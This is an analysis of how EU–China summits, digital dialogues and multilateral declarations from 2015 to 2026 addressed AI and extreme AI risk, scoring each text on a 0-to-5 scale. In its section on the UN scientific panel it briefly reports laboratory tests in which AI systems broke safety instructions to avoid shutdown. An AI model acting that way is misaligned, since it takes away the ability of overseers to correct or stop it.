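European politicians hold parts of this view about China in general. "Our relationship with China cannot be separated from Europe's security," said Nicolás Pascual de la Parte, a spokesman for the centre-right EPP, in the EPP Group's *The only possible policy with China is to look them in the* (2026). His group, the largest in the European Parliament with 184 members, accuses China of espionage and of helping Russia's war. In October 2026 Parliament voted by 454 to 86, with 110 abstentions, for a recommendation to strengthen protection of critical technologies and coordinate with the United States and the G7, according to The Brussels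 Times' *EU confronts China's economic power as ties hit critical point over Ukraine*. Parliament also voted by 542 to 37 for its *Recommendation for the Council, for the Commission or for the Vice-President* on closer work with like-minded partners in East Asia.

However, neither Parliament nor the EPP draws the strict conclusion. The October recommendation supports dialogue with China on global challenges, peace and security. Pascual de la Parte wants to engage "where our interests converge", which could easily include stopping terrorists from using AI.

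### What the EU agrees with its partners

The security camp's preferred alternative already exists. The EU has digital partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada, and ministers from each country meet the Commission in a Digital Partnership Council. The Commission's summary of a year of this work, in the Council of the EU's *An International Digital Strategy for the European Union* (2026), lists cooperation on AI research and governance across the four councils. Practical projects include research with Japan on 6G mobile networks built around AI, and South Korea has joined Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The Commission is also trying to link these four countries and India in a network, starting with technical staff.

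Canada offers the clearest comparison with China. On 8 December 2025 its AI minister, Evan Solomon, and Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen signed a memorandum of understanding on AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the European Union to deepen their collaboration on artificial intelligence* (2025). The Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025) contains more detail. The two sides intend to:

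- deepen contact on AI safety between Canada's AI safety institute and the EU's AI Office, and possibly plan joint safety research later;
- exchange information on AI standards;
- start exploratory talks on accepting each other's checks that AI products meet legal requirements;
- explore joint research on new AI architectures and on agents;
- keep working through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose founding members in 2024 included the EU and all four digital partners, but not China.

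The EU and China have nothing comparable, and no agreement puts the AI Office in regular contact with a Chinese counterpart. The Commission's stocktake, dated 4 June 2026, doesn't mention China. It mentions a technology meeting with India planned for 15 July, but not the digital dialogue due in Beijing on 23 June.

The Canadian statement is weaker evidence about extreme risk. It scores 2 on the scale from 0 to 5 because neither side named mass casualties or loss of control. Most of its verbs are "explore" and "continue", much like those in the October trade statement with China. But the EU and Canada have two technical bodies with instructions to work together, which the EU and China lack. Staff at these bodies can take up dangerous capabilities without waiting for a minister to put them on an agenda.

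Even an excellent test for biological misuse, agreed between Brussels and Ottawa, would not bind Chinese developers that sell in neither market.

### Talks that transfer no technology

The usual reply to the security case is that countries can discuss a danger without handing over technology. In 1963, for example, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct teleprinter link for emergencies. They encrypted the messages with tapes of random characters on commercially available machines, so neither had to show the other how its secret codes worked.

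For AI, the answer depends on what the two sides would exchange:

| Possible exchange | What the other side could gain |
|---|---|
| Name and number of an official to call in an emergency | Almost nothing |
| Warning that AI agents are attacking networks | Knowledge of the attack, and perhaps of an unrepaired weakness |
| List of the dangers that each side tests for | A little insight into priorities |
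| The test questions themselves | Possible help in building a weapon or cheating on the test |
| Methods for making agents follow instructions | Better products and military systems |

The leak argument is strong against the last two rows but weak against the first two. A security hawk could therefore reasonably oppose joint laboratories and still want the phone number. But even proposals that seem modest need checking. According to 王, Miao Wei used the Hangzhou round table to ask countries to cooperate more closely on law enforcement against cross-border crimes involving AI. That would transfer no technology, but it could mean giving names to Chinese police. The European Parliament has urged member states to suspend their extradition treaties with China (*EP resolutions*, 2026).

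Europe can reduce the surveillance problem by refusing to sign statements of shared principles and limiting any joint text to procedures. Beijing could still publish a flattering readout, but it could do that after a UN meeting too. Multilateral bodies are also a poor place to discuss vulnerabilities, because no government will tell 190 delegations about an unrepaired weakness in its power grid.

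The United States has agreed to its own AI incident channel with China, so it could hardly object to the EU having one. It could reasonably object if the EU used the channel to share information from American companies, and the EU would need a rule against doing so.

### Four questions of fact

Much of the disagreement between advocates and critics comes down to four questions that evidence could help to answer.

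1. Did the EU and China ever really discuss extreme AI risk? If they did and nothing followed, the reciprocity camp has another failed dialogue to point to. If they never got that far, the disappointing record of past talks is mostly a record of talks about other things.

2. Do commercial disputes push the subject aside? Both camps could use a yes. Critics would say that Brussels should settle the disputes first, and supporters of risk talks would say that the subject needs a separate channel.

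3. Can scientists separate safety research from research that makes AI more capable? If they usually can't, joint research with China is hard to defend, although emergency contacts and incident warnings would remain possible.

4. Would an EU–China channel do anything that others cannot? Washington and Beijing are setting up their own, the UN has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and several European governments talk to China directly. If those cover everything useful, even a small risk of leaks or lost leverage is a reason not to add another.

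## How AI appeared in summit texts and digital cooperation, 2015–2020

EU and Chinese leaders agreed on three full joint statements between 2015 and 2020, none of which contains the words "artificial intelligence". AI first appears in the published accounts of a ministerial video call in September 2020. The table places the period's main texts on the scale from 0 to 5.

| Date | Text | Who approved it | What it contains on AI | Level |
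|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 June 2015 | Statement of the 17th summit | Both sides | Nothing | 0 |
| 28 September 2015 | Declaration on 5G mobile networks | Both sides | Nothing in the announced aims | 0 |
| 16 July 2018 | Statement of the 20th summit | Both sides | Nothing | 0 |
| 9 April 2019 | Statement of the 21st summit | Both sides | Nothing | 0 |
| 22 June 2020 | Account of the 22nd summit | EU only | Nothing | 0 |
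| 10 September 2020 | Accounts of the first High-level Digital Dialogue | Each side its own | AI as a topic in an exchange on digital policy | 2 |
| 14 September 2020 | Account of the leaders' video meeting | EU only | Nothing | 0 |

### 2015: the digital economy and 5G

European Council President Donald Tusk, European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker and Chinese Premier Li Keqiang met in Brussels on 29 June 2015. The closest their *EU-China Summit joint statement* (2015) came to mentioning AI was point 9 of 33, which acknowledged "the key role of the digital economy" and promised closer cooperation on information and communication technology (ICT).

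The leaders used alarming language about other subjects. In point 19 they called climate change "one of the greatest threats facing humanity", and elsewhere they dealt with terrorism and Iran's nuclear programme. Evidently, a summit statement could include a danger to everyone if both governments recognised it as one.

They also set aside part of the next session of their economic and trade dialogue for the digital economy. At that session, in Beijing on 28 September, Günther Oettinger, the EU's digital commissioner, and Miao Wei, China's minister of industry and information technology, signed an agreement on 5G mobile networks. The State Council of China's *China, EU sign key partnership on 5G networks* (2015) called it a milestone. Eleven years later, Miao was the participant at the Hangzhou round table who called for more research on AI safety.

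According to EUbusiness, the two sides wanted joint research, common technical standards, agreement on promising radio frequencies and, by the end of 2015, a worldwide understanding of what 5G would be. Every phone and mast has to follow the standard, so a company whose patented methods it includes can charge the rest of the industry for using them. The Commission expected a "standardisation race" to begin in 2016.

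The EU also wanted reciprocity, with European companies joining China's publicly funded 5G research on the same terms Chinese companies already had in Europe, according to the Commission's release in TelecomTV's *The EU and China signed a key partnership on 5G*. So by 2015 the two sides were already dealing with a new technology by agreeing on standards, funding research and arguing about access. When AI came up five years later, they put it on a similar agenda.

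### 2018 and 2019: room for cyberspace, none for AI

The summits of 2016 and 2017 ended without a joint statement because the two sides disagreed about the South China Sea and trade. Agence Europe's *EU and China commit in joint declaration to contributing actively to success* reported that the leaders also failed to adopt a climate text in June 2017 and again that December, for reasons unrelated to climate. They adopted it in Beijing on 16 July 2018. The EU and China therefore did not keep climate separate from their other disputes in 2017, although advocates of AI talks often cite it as a subject that they do keep separate.

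The main statement of the 2018 summit has 44 points, and Xinhua's Chinese text of it does not contain the term for AI. Several points cover related subjects. The two sides said they would open their industry associations, standards bodies and research projects to each other and continue their ICT dialogue. They would also use the Cyber Taskforce to develop rules for how states should behave in cyberspace, building on the work of United Nations experts.

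China had published its national AI plan a year earlier, and the Commission had published its own AI strategy in April 2018. The officials who negotiated the digital points must have known about AI. They probably regarded it as part of the digital economy, covered by the general wording on standards and research.

The EU came closer to a position on AI and China in its March 2019 strategy paper, which treated AI as a matter of Europe's own competitiveness. The paper can't be scored as an EU–China text because China had no part in it, but its treatment of AI corresponds roughly to level 1.

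Four weeks later, on 9 April, the leaders met in Brussels and again left AI out of their joint statement. In the EEAS's *EU-China Summit Joint statement* (2019), they promised to cooperate against "malicious activities in cyberspace", including theft of intellectual property. They called 5G networks the future "basic backbone" of economic and social development and welcomed further exchanges about them.

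By 2019, 5G had become a security matter. According to Agence Europe's *China commits to work on issue of industrial subsidies at WTO* (2019), that year's commitments meant that the EU would not shut Chinese suppliers such as Huawei out of its networks, and that Beijing would not demand information from those companies under its 2017 intelligence law. The joint statement does not express either promise in those terms. The two sides had treated 5G as an industrial opportunity in 2015, and in under four years it had come to raise fears of espionage, yet the agreed text still described it mainly as infrastructure for growth. Fears about AI are likewise likely to appear in such texts later than they arose among officials.

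Beijing sent new drafts on the Saturday, Sunday and Monday before the summit, improving its offers on market access and forced technology transfer, according to Eurasia Review's *EU, China Agree On Joint Statement, Beijing Makes Last-Ditch Concessions*. François Godement, in an analysis for the French think tank Institut Montaigne (2019), thought China needed a joint statement badly enough to accept deadlines it would normally have resisted. The EU had leverage over the wording that weekend and used it on trade, and there is no sign that anyone asked for a sentence on AI.

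### The last full joint statement

The April 2019 text appears to be the last full joint statement from an EU–China summit. For the June 2020 summit, the EU published only a press release by its own two presidents. The next statement the two sides adopted at a summit appears to be the European Council's *Joint EU-China press statement on climate* (2025), which covers only climate.

In 2019 EU and Chinese leaders promised to adopt a new cooperation agenda by their next summit, to follow the one that ran to 2020. It would have been an obvious place to set out what the two sides wanted to do about AI. In September 2020, however, the EU made the agenda conditional on "significant progress" in talks on an investment agreement. The talks reached a political deal that December, but the European Parliament froze ratification in May 2021 after China sanctioned some of its members, and the new agenda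 never appeared.

EU and Chinese leaders last approved a broad common text more than three years before ChatGPT was released, so anything they have said to each other about frontier AI is known from readouts, if it is known at all.

### June 2020: rights and data

The leaders held their 22nd summit by video on 22 June 2020. According to the European Council's *EU-China Summit* (2020), the EU insisted that new digital technologies "must go hand in hand" with fundamental rights and data protection, and it raised cybersecurity and disinformation. The text scores 0 because the scale requires the word "AI" or an obvious equivalent, although "new digital technologies" can be read to include AI and European officials probably had facial recognition in mind.

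Most of the release concerns the investment agreement, subsidies, Hong Kong and the pandemic. The EU also complained that progress on the 2019 promises was "limited", a complaint its officials were still making about trade in 2026.

### The first High-level Digital Dialogue

Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, and Vice-Premier Liu He opened the High-level Digital Dialogue by video on 10 September 2020. The commissioners for research, the internal market and justice joined Vestager. Four vice-ministers joined Liu, from the bodies in charge of industry, customs, science and finance.

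Both sides confirm that AI was on the agenda. The European Commission lists five topics: ICT standards, AI, the safety of products sold online, digital taxation, and research and innovation. The State Council of China names communications standards, AI and the safety of non-food products.

Neither side published any details of what was said about AI. The Commission reports that the two sides "updated each other" on their approaches to digital policy and presented their views where these differed. It also says that Vestager's team presented the EU's digital strategy, of which a white paper on AI was a central part. This just meets level 2, an exchange about AI rules, although the reader has to infer that the general description covers AI. Neither account suggests that the two sides discussed mass casualties or loss of control.

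The two accounts differ more in how they present the meeting. In the Commission's release, Vestager said the dialogue was needed partly to address "divergences", and named reciprocity, data protection and fundamental rights. In the Chinese account, she speaks only of the two sides' key roles and their common interest in stronger digital cooperation. Liu called for both sides to "pool wisdom", and promised fair competition and better protection of intellectual property.

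Beijing was probably more interested in data security than in AI that week. Two days earlier, Foreign Minister Wang Yi had launched an Initiative on Global Data Security in response to an American campaign to keep Chinese companies out of telecoms networks and apps. An EU official told the South China Morning Post's Stuart Lau that Liu did not mention the initiative directly but referred to its "spirit" (Lau, in *China-EU relations*).

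The only result was an agreement to continue. On 14 September Charles Michel, von der Leyen and Angela Merkel, whose government then held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, spoke to Xi Jinping by video. The European Council's *EU-China Leaders' Meeting* (2020) records that leaders welcomed the digital dialogue and hoped for "concrete progress" on ICT standards, product safety, and research and innovation. Four days earlier, the ministers had discussed these subjects as well as digital taxation and AI, which are missing from the leaders' list.

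AI had appeared in the dialogue for the first time, but the leaders did not name it among their priorities. This does not show that anyone vetoed it. Leaders tend to name subjects on which they expect results, and recalling an unsafe toy is easier than reconciling two systems of AI regulation. At the same meeting, the leaders created a separate high-level dialogue on environment and climate to pursue "ambitious joint commitments".

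### Why AI meant standards, industry and ethics

Each side's organisation of AI policy at home largely explains the agenda. In the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* of July 2017, China's State Council aimed to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan also called for ethical norms, technical standards and a system for assessing the safety of AI, and said that development had to remain controllable. These passages were brief compared with those on research and industry, and Chinese officials carrying out the plan had much more to gain in Brussels from technology, standards and customers than from discussing disasters. In *China's Policy Paper on the European Union* (December 2018), the Chinese government asked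 Europeans to ease their export controls on high technology.

Vestager's mission letter, quoted by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, instructed her to coordinate a European approach to AI "including its human and ethical implications" within the Commission's first 100 days. The Commission published the resulting white paper, *On Artificial Intelligence*, in February 2020. Half of it dealt with investment and half with trust. In the half on trust, the Commission proposed legal requirements for "high-risk" uses, which it would identify mainly by sector and purpose. For example, a system that helps select job applicants would count as high-risk because it could discriminate against them, and software in a self-driving car might count because it could fail to recognise an obstacle.

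This method sorted AI by what people use it for, so it gave little guidance on a general-purpose model that a company might sell for writing emails and a terrorist might use to plan an attack. The EU added special duties for such models to the AI Act only during the negotiations of 2022 and 2023. The white paper also excluded military AI. If Liu had asked Vestager in September 2020 how Europe meant to keep powerful models under human control, she would have had no legislation to show him.

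Ethics was also where the two sides disagreed in public. The EU wanted to talk about fundamental rights, which for China raised the subject of surveillance in Xinjiang. Standards and product safety were easier subjects. In October 2019 the College of Europe (2019) announced a Brussels conference on digital links with China. The announcement was typical of the time in grouping AI with 5G, supercomputers and robotics as technologies in which both sides wanted to invest heavily.

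### How much the silence proves

Few governments discussed extreme AI risk with anyone before 2023, so its absence from EU–China texts is weak evidence that Brussels or Beijing avoided it. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* of international summits on AI starts in June 2020. Its early entries, mostly on meetings with Canada, Japan, South Korea and India, concern cooperation, ethics and standards. EU leaders were not raising loss of control with friendly governments either. The risks of AI first appear in entries from September 2023, when G20 leaders met in India. The first global AI safety summit took place in Britain that November.

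The technology also gave EU and Chinese leaders less reason to warn about AI risk. In 2019 the best language models could write a few plausible paragraphs before becoming incoherent, and a premier's proposal for a joint warning about them would have puzzled his own officials.

Documents from both the EU and China had nonetheless raised the prospect of superhuman AI. In a 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament noted that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. In May 2019, a group of Chinese research institutions and companies issued the *Beijing AI Principles*, which called for continued research on the potential risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. Either government could have drawn on these domestic texts to raise the subject, but neither had made it policy.

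The silence on ordinary AI governance is harder to excuse. In June 2019, two months after the Brussels summit, China and the EU both endorsed the G20's AI principles, which include safety and human-centred values, so they could agree on wording about AI in a multilateral forum. On 30 June 2020, eight days after the EU–China summit, EU leaders discussed the ethical use of AI with South Korea. The Council's timeline has no such entry for China until 1 April 2022. That entry is headed "EU-China summit emphasises importance of trustworthy and ethical AI", but according to the text beneath, the EU raised the point, so it would score 2 at most.

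EU and Chinese ministers agreed in 2020 to continue their digital dialogue, but neither they nor the officials in the lower-level ICT dialogue met again until 2023, according to the European Commission. When other governments began to take extreme AI risk seriously, the ministers had held one video call on digital policy and had published nothing about what they said on AI.

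## Whether the September 2023 digital dialogue discussed extreme AI risk

Věra Jourová went to Beijing in September 2023 planning to discuss extreme AI risk, and she spoke publicly of "extreme risks" during the visit. The official accounts of her meeting with Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing on 18 September do not mention such risks. She probably raised the subject, if only briefly, but nobody has published Zhang's reply.

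### The plan to propose a panel

The proposal Jourová was to take to Beijing came from Ursula von der Leyen. At the G20 summit in India on 10 September, she called for an AI body similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), according to Research Professional News' *Commission president Ursula von der Leyen wants IPCC-like body*. The IPCC reviews published climate research so that governments can start from the same facts. Three days later, in her *2023 State of the Union Address* to the European Parliament, she read out a one-sentence warning that hundreds of AI developers and academics had signed that May. The warning ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

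Von der Leyen wanted the new body to include scientists, technology companies and independent experts, and to cover AI's benefits as well as its risks. The idea was already circulating, according to *DW Weekly #128* (2023), Digital Watch's newsletter on digital policy. In her passage on AI, she talked about working with Europe's "partners" and did not name China.

Jourová, who had recently taken over digital policy from Margrethe Vestager, planned to promote the panel to Zhang, according to the South China Morning Post's *In whirlwind China trip, EU digital boss will pitch AI global governing*. The article quotes the argument that the EU and China "need to discuss the extreme risks" and how global governance could deal with them. Officials gave biological hazards, cyber risks and extinction as examples of topics on which talks involving China would be useful. Nothing published about the 2015–2020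 meetings is as explicit.

The newspaper also mentioned an experiment from the year before, in which an AI system for developing medicines designed 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in six hours. The experiment gave officials a concrete danger to raise in a meeting, though it did not show that amateurs could build chemical weapons, because making such a molecule is much harder than designing it on a computer.

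But Jourová had only about 24 hours in Beijing and several other things to do. She planned to pass on European companies' complaints, sign an agreement on product safety and object to the use of AI to watch Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The EU had also just announced an investigation into Chinese subsidies for electric cars.

### What the two sides reported

The European Commission published the fuller official account. It lists AI among five main subjects, along with platforms and data regulation, research and innovation, industrial data, and the safety of products sold online. The Commission wrote that both sides "exchanged views" on AI. The Commission's team presented progress on the AI Act and stressed that AI should be used ethically and with full respect for human rights "in the light of recent UN reports". The Commission wrote only one thing about the Chinese side's contribution, which was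 that China gave updates on its digital policies and practices.

Jourová and Zhang could have gone through each other's AI rules in detail without discussing extreme risk. The European Parliament and the national governments were still negotiating the AI Act, and did not agree on the extra duties for models with systemic risk until that December. China's first rules for generative AI, in effect since 15 August, dealt largely with training data and what chatbots may tell the public.

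The word "risk" appears in the Commission's release only in a sentence on de-risking, about threats to Europe's supply chains, infrastructure and technology security. Jourová called the discussion "frank", which in diplomatic language usually means that the two sides disagreed openly. The release also quotes a remark on the "distinct approaches and systems" that the EU and China have for AI and data, which the Polish version, the European Commission's *UE–Chiny* (2023), attributes to Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market.

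China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave AI even less space. Its *Chinese vice premier stresses high-level opening up in digital area* (2023) only lists AI, between digital policy and communications standards, among the subjects that the two sides discussed in depth. The rest is about common interests, practical cooperation and welcoming foreign companies. It reports Jourová as saying that the EU and China have a good foundation for digital cooperation, and mentions no criticism from her. Reuters' *China and EU Hold Talks on AI, Cross-Border Data Flow* (2023), which draws on both accounts, doesn't mention dangers from AI either.

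### What Jourová said in public

The Italian news agency ANSA reported quite different remarks. Jourová said that "the extreme risks posed by the exponential growth of AI" would require effective global governance at the multilateral level. She added that dialogue with China was necessary even though the EU and Chinese approaches were far apart.

Jourová also said she had told Zhang and his colleagues that a clear commitment to universal human rights was needed, and had referred to a UN report on the use of AI against human rights in Xinjiang. She said the two sides agreed to contribute to a process announced by UN Secretary-General António Guterres. Guterres was setting up an AI advisory body that was to make recommendations on global governance by the end of the year. Jourová said China had expressed willingness to take part in international forums.

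| Account | Mentions AI? | Mentions risk from AI? | Mentions extreme risk? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press release, European Commission | Yes, with the AI Act | By implication, through ethics and human rights | No | 2 |
| News report, Xinhua | Yes, as a topic | No | No | 1 |
| Jourová's remarks, ANSA | Yes | Yes, including abuses in Xinjiang | Yes, without examples | 3 |

Jourová's phrase "extreme risks" is vague on its own. Her remarks reach level 3 only because her officials had explained the phrase days earlier, naming biological hazards, cyber risks and extinction.

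It is less clear whether she said this to Zhang. ANSA describes her as speaking at the dialogue, but the human-rights demand is the only remark it explicitly says she made in her talks with Chinese counterparts. She could have made the remark about extreme risks only to journalists.

The South China Morning Post's preview and ANSA's report both contain "extreme risks", "exponential" growth and "global governance", which suggests that the point was in her briefing. Commissioners usually raise the points they have prepared for a meeting. The UN process that she says the two sides agreed to support was also a natural response to the argument for global governance.

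The Commission's silence is weaker evidence against this than it looks, because its release is milder than Jourová's own remarks in other respects too. The release refers to "recent UN reports" without naming Xinjiang, although she told reporters on 19 September that she had raised the region with Chinese officials, according to Catterall's (2023) AFP report, *Top EU official says 'unpredictability' of Chinese law worries foreign firms*. However, a warning about extreme risks such as engineered pathogens would not have embarrassed her hosts as Xinjiang did, so the Commission had little diplomatic reason to leave it out, especially since its president had given Parliament the same warning five days before. Perhaps Jourová spent so little time on it that the officials writing the release didn't think it worth mentioning.

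The other records of her trip also suggest that extreme risk was a minor subject. The AFP report deals mostly with unclear data laws and slow procedures. It touches on dangers from AI when it mentions Jourová's concerns about Xinjiang and, in passing, worries in Brussels about vulnerabilities that AI could create. The European Chamber's *Luncheon with Vice-President Jourova* (2023) does not mention AI among the issues companies raised with her on the day of the dialogue, which ranged from data transfers to the trade deficit. Two outside experts quoted in Digital Watch's *European Commission and China hold second high-level digital dialogue* discussed Europe's economic autonomy and China's data rules.

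On 19 September Jourová visited Tsinghua University. The meeting included members of its Institute for AI Industry Research, whose dean, Zhang Yaqin, had signed the AI extinction warning in May. Tsinghua University's *European Commission Vice-President Visits Tsinghua Institute for AI International Governance* (2023) mentions only a conversation about regulation, ethics and education. Universities tend to write blandly about official visitors, so the participants may have discussed more than it mentions.

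The dialogue scores 3 on the scale from 0 to 5, based on a generous reading of one agency report. Someone who wanted proof that Zhang heard the warning would give it a 2. A 4 would be too high because no Chinese account mentions any danger from AI.

### What the two sides agreed to do

The clearest result was an action plan on the safety of products sold online. The Commission and China's customs administration agreed to exchange information rapidly about unsafe products, hold regular workshops on laws and good practice, and train online sellers in EU safety rules. The two sides also agreed to resume the technical dialogue on information and communication technology. They found no solution on industrial data and referred the problem to the following week's economic dialogue.

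None of these results concerned AI risk. The technical dialogue could have taken it up later, but the Commission did not give it that task in the release. Under the product-safety plan, each side quickly tells the other what went wrong, which advocates of AI talks also want. Max Stauffer's later proposal for sharing data on AI incidents depends on the same procedure. In 2023 the two sides set it up for goods such as faulty chargers and dangerous toys, which kill very few people. Both customs services already knew how to identify these goods and remove them from sale, whereas neither government had an agreed way to identify a dangerous AI model.

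The promise to support Guterres's process came closest to an agreement on AI risk, but it appears only in Jourová's account. In its release, the Commission promised a European contribution to the UN discussions and did not mention a Chinese one. Her version is more believable because in October 2023 China's foreign ministry published a Global AI Governance Initiative that supported UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI. MIRI, an American research group that warns against building superintelligence, quotes the passage in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

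### Bletchley Park, six weeks later

On 1 November 2023, the EU and China both accepted much stronger wording in a declaration at the first global AI safety summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. According to Table.Media's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU issued the declaration.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, says the most capable AI models have the potential to cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they named both deliberate misuse and problems controlling systems that do not do what people intend. EU officials had listed the same dangers before Jourová's trip, along with human extinction, which the declaration does not say AI could cause. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) overstated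 the text when it reported that governments had agreed on a "potentially catastrophic risk to humanity".

The same text would score at least 4 if it were an agreement between only the EU and China. The signatories also resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier risks, which would be a reasonable argument for a 5. Both governments must have been willing to mention the subject in the autumn of 2023, so a taboo doesn't explain why there is so little sign of it in the Beijing dialogue.

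### Why the wording was possible at Bletchley

One explanation is that Bletchley was multilateral. In Beijing, an agreed sentence on extreme risk would have been a bilateral deal, made on the same day that Jourová criticised surveillance in Xinjiang and demanded better treatment for European companies. At Bletchley, Britain chaired the summit and neither side had to make concessions to the other. The Bletchley declaration refers to human rights without accusing any country, and it welcomes policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity, a theme that China stresses in UN debates on AI. The EU and China had done something similar in 2019, when they left AI out of their summit statement but accepted the G20's AI principles two months later.

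The Bletchley summit spent two days on AI alone, and its host wanted a declaration from the start. The digital dialogue covered at least four other subjects, and there is no sign that Jourová asked Zhang for a joint text on AI. China also published its Global AI Governance Initiative between the two meetings, so its delegates came to Britain with an official position that Zhang may not have had. The contrast between the meetings therefore does not prove that the two sides tried to agree in Beijing and failed.

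The other explanation is that signing had almost no downside for them. The declaration includes no deadlines, no inspections and no limits on AI development. It uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, and the signatories twice reserved the right to classify risks or make policy according to their "national circumstances". With so many signatories, it would also be hard to blame any one of them if nothing happened.

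If China signed because signing required little of it, it should have held back from anything more demanding. On the second day of the summit, ten countries, the EU and a group of AI companies recognised the importance of governments and developers working together on safety testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China is not among those named, but that doesn't show what it would have done if asked to join. Chinese representatives did not take part in the second day's talks, as WTAQ, an American radio station, reported, and a journalist asked Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, why he had not invited them to discuss testing.

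The weakness of the commitments also can't explain the difference between the two meetings on its own. A line saying that the two sides had discussed catastrophic risks would have been just as unenforceable, yet neither the Commission's account nor Xinhua's included one. Most likely, the weak commitments made it easy for both governments to sign, and the British summit also gave them a prepared text on this subject that they could accept without doing each other a favour.

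The Carnegie Endowment credits the inclusion of senior Chinese figures at the Bletchley summit, along with the extinction warning, with making AI safety a legitimate policy priority in China, though still second to economic growth. After the summit, a group of Chinese experts with international contacts developed the country's AI safety body, CnAISDA. The digital dialogue produced nothing comparable on AI safety, although Jourová had gone to Beijing partly to discuss it.

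### What became of the panel proposal

No published account confirms that Jourová put the panel proposal to Zhang. In ANSA's report, she speaks about Guterres's process instead. She may have changed her approach deliberately, because China was more likely to support a UN initiative than one from Brussels. Guterres had already committed to an advisory body by then, so an EU–China agreement to contribute would have supported his plan rather than started it.

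Other governments then took up the idea in two forms. The first came from the Bletchley summit, where Sunak spoke of a pledge to set up an international panel on AI risk, according to the Oman Observer's *At UK's AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing*. Britain commissioned a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI from academics led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and advised by a panel of representatives from the participating countries. All the countries at the summit welcomed the plan, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), so both the EU and China supported it.

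The second is closer to what von der Leyen had proposed. On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly established an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington, says it resulted directly from a recommendation by Guterres's advisory body. According to Jourová, Brussels and Beijing had agreed in 2023 to contribute to this process. Costa Rica and Spain, an EU member, led the work on the resolution.

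The Assembly appointed the 40 members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The US representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). China and European countries voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026), so the EU was closer to China than to the United States on this question.

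The EU and China still wanted different things from the panel. Speaking for the EU and several other countries, the representative of Cyprus asked the members to protect the panel's scientific excellence and independence. China's representative wanted the panel to treat capacity-building, which mostly means helping poorer countries use and develop AI, as a "core issue". A panel that concentrated on capacity-building would have less time for extreme risk, though neither aim rules out work on it.

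The panel's members come from many countries, including two from China and ten from EU states. Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa are co-chairs. The panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* (2026). The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that the gap between AI's rapidly improving capabilities and effective ways of managing the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It says that novices could use AI maliciously in biotechnology and cybersecurity, and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

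Chinese and European experts have put their names to a report that covers most of what EU officials wanted to discuss in 2023. They serve in a personal capacity and accept the report in broad terms, without necessarily endorsing every point, so it is not an agreement between their governments. At the IPCC, which von der Leyen took as her model, member governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. An AI panel with that rule would have forced Brussels and Beijing to negotiate over the words "catastrophic outcomes". That could have weakened the warning, but it would also have shown how much of it both governments accept.

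## What the summits of December 2023 and July 2025 said about AI

EU and Chinese leaders met in Beijing on 7 December 2023, five weeks after both sides accepted the Bletchley Declaration. They discussed AI, and von der Leyen spoke to journalists afterwards about its "big risks". At the next summit, in July 2025, Xi Jinping offered to cooperate on AI, but the EU's press release does not mention AI. The two sides agreed on a climate statement that day despite a bitter trade dispute, so the dispute can't fully explain why they issued no similar statement on AI.

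### December 2023

The summit ended without a joint statement, as the European Values Center noted in *A Display of Divergence*, so the evidence is again each side's own account. The Europeans described what they wanted on AI in three rather different ways.

Before the talks, von der Leyen told Xi she hoped to increase cooperation on "global rules for artificial intelligence". In the press release, EU officials treated AI as part of the digital economy. They asked for a level playing field, meaning equal conditions of competition, and for respect for human rights. IEU Monitoring (2023), a news site on EU affairs, reproduced both texts.

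Von der Leyen said the most about AI at the press conference. In her *Statement by President von der Leyen at the joint press conference*, she argued that market forces alone would not reconcile safety with innovation. She said companies could adopt voluntary safeguards quickly, but binding rules would eventually be needed. She mentioned China's Global AI Governance Initiative alongside the EU's AI Act, on which negotiators in Brussels reached a deal late the following evening. She said the two sides governed AI differently but had agreed to seek global cooperation on it.

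She did not say which risks she meant. In September she had read the extinction warning to the European Parliament, so she may well have been thinking of catastrophes, but "big risks" could also refer to discrimination or disinformation. Her remarks score 2 on the scale from 0 to 5.

Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, spoke alongside her and did not mention AI. *Remarks by President Charles Michel at the press conference* lists climate change, health and poor countries' debts among the global problems on which the EU and China could work together. Michel called for bilateral frameworks on AI only after leaving office.

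Michel may simply have kept to his mandate. On 30 June 2023 the heads of the 27 national governments had agreed on six areas for cooperation with China. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2023), these were climate and biodiversity, health and pandemics, food security, disasters, debt relief and humanitarian aid. The list did not include AI, but von der Leyen, whose Commission drafted the AI Act, went beyond it.

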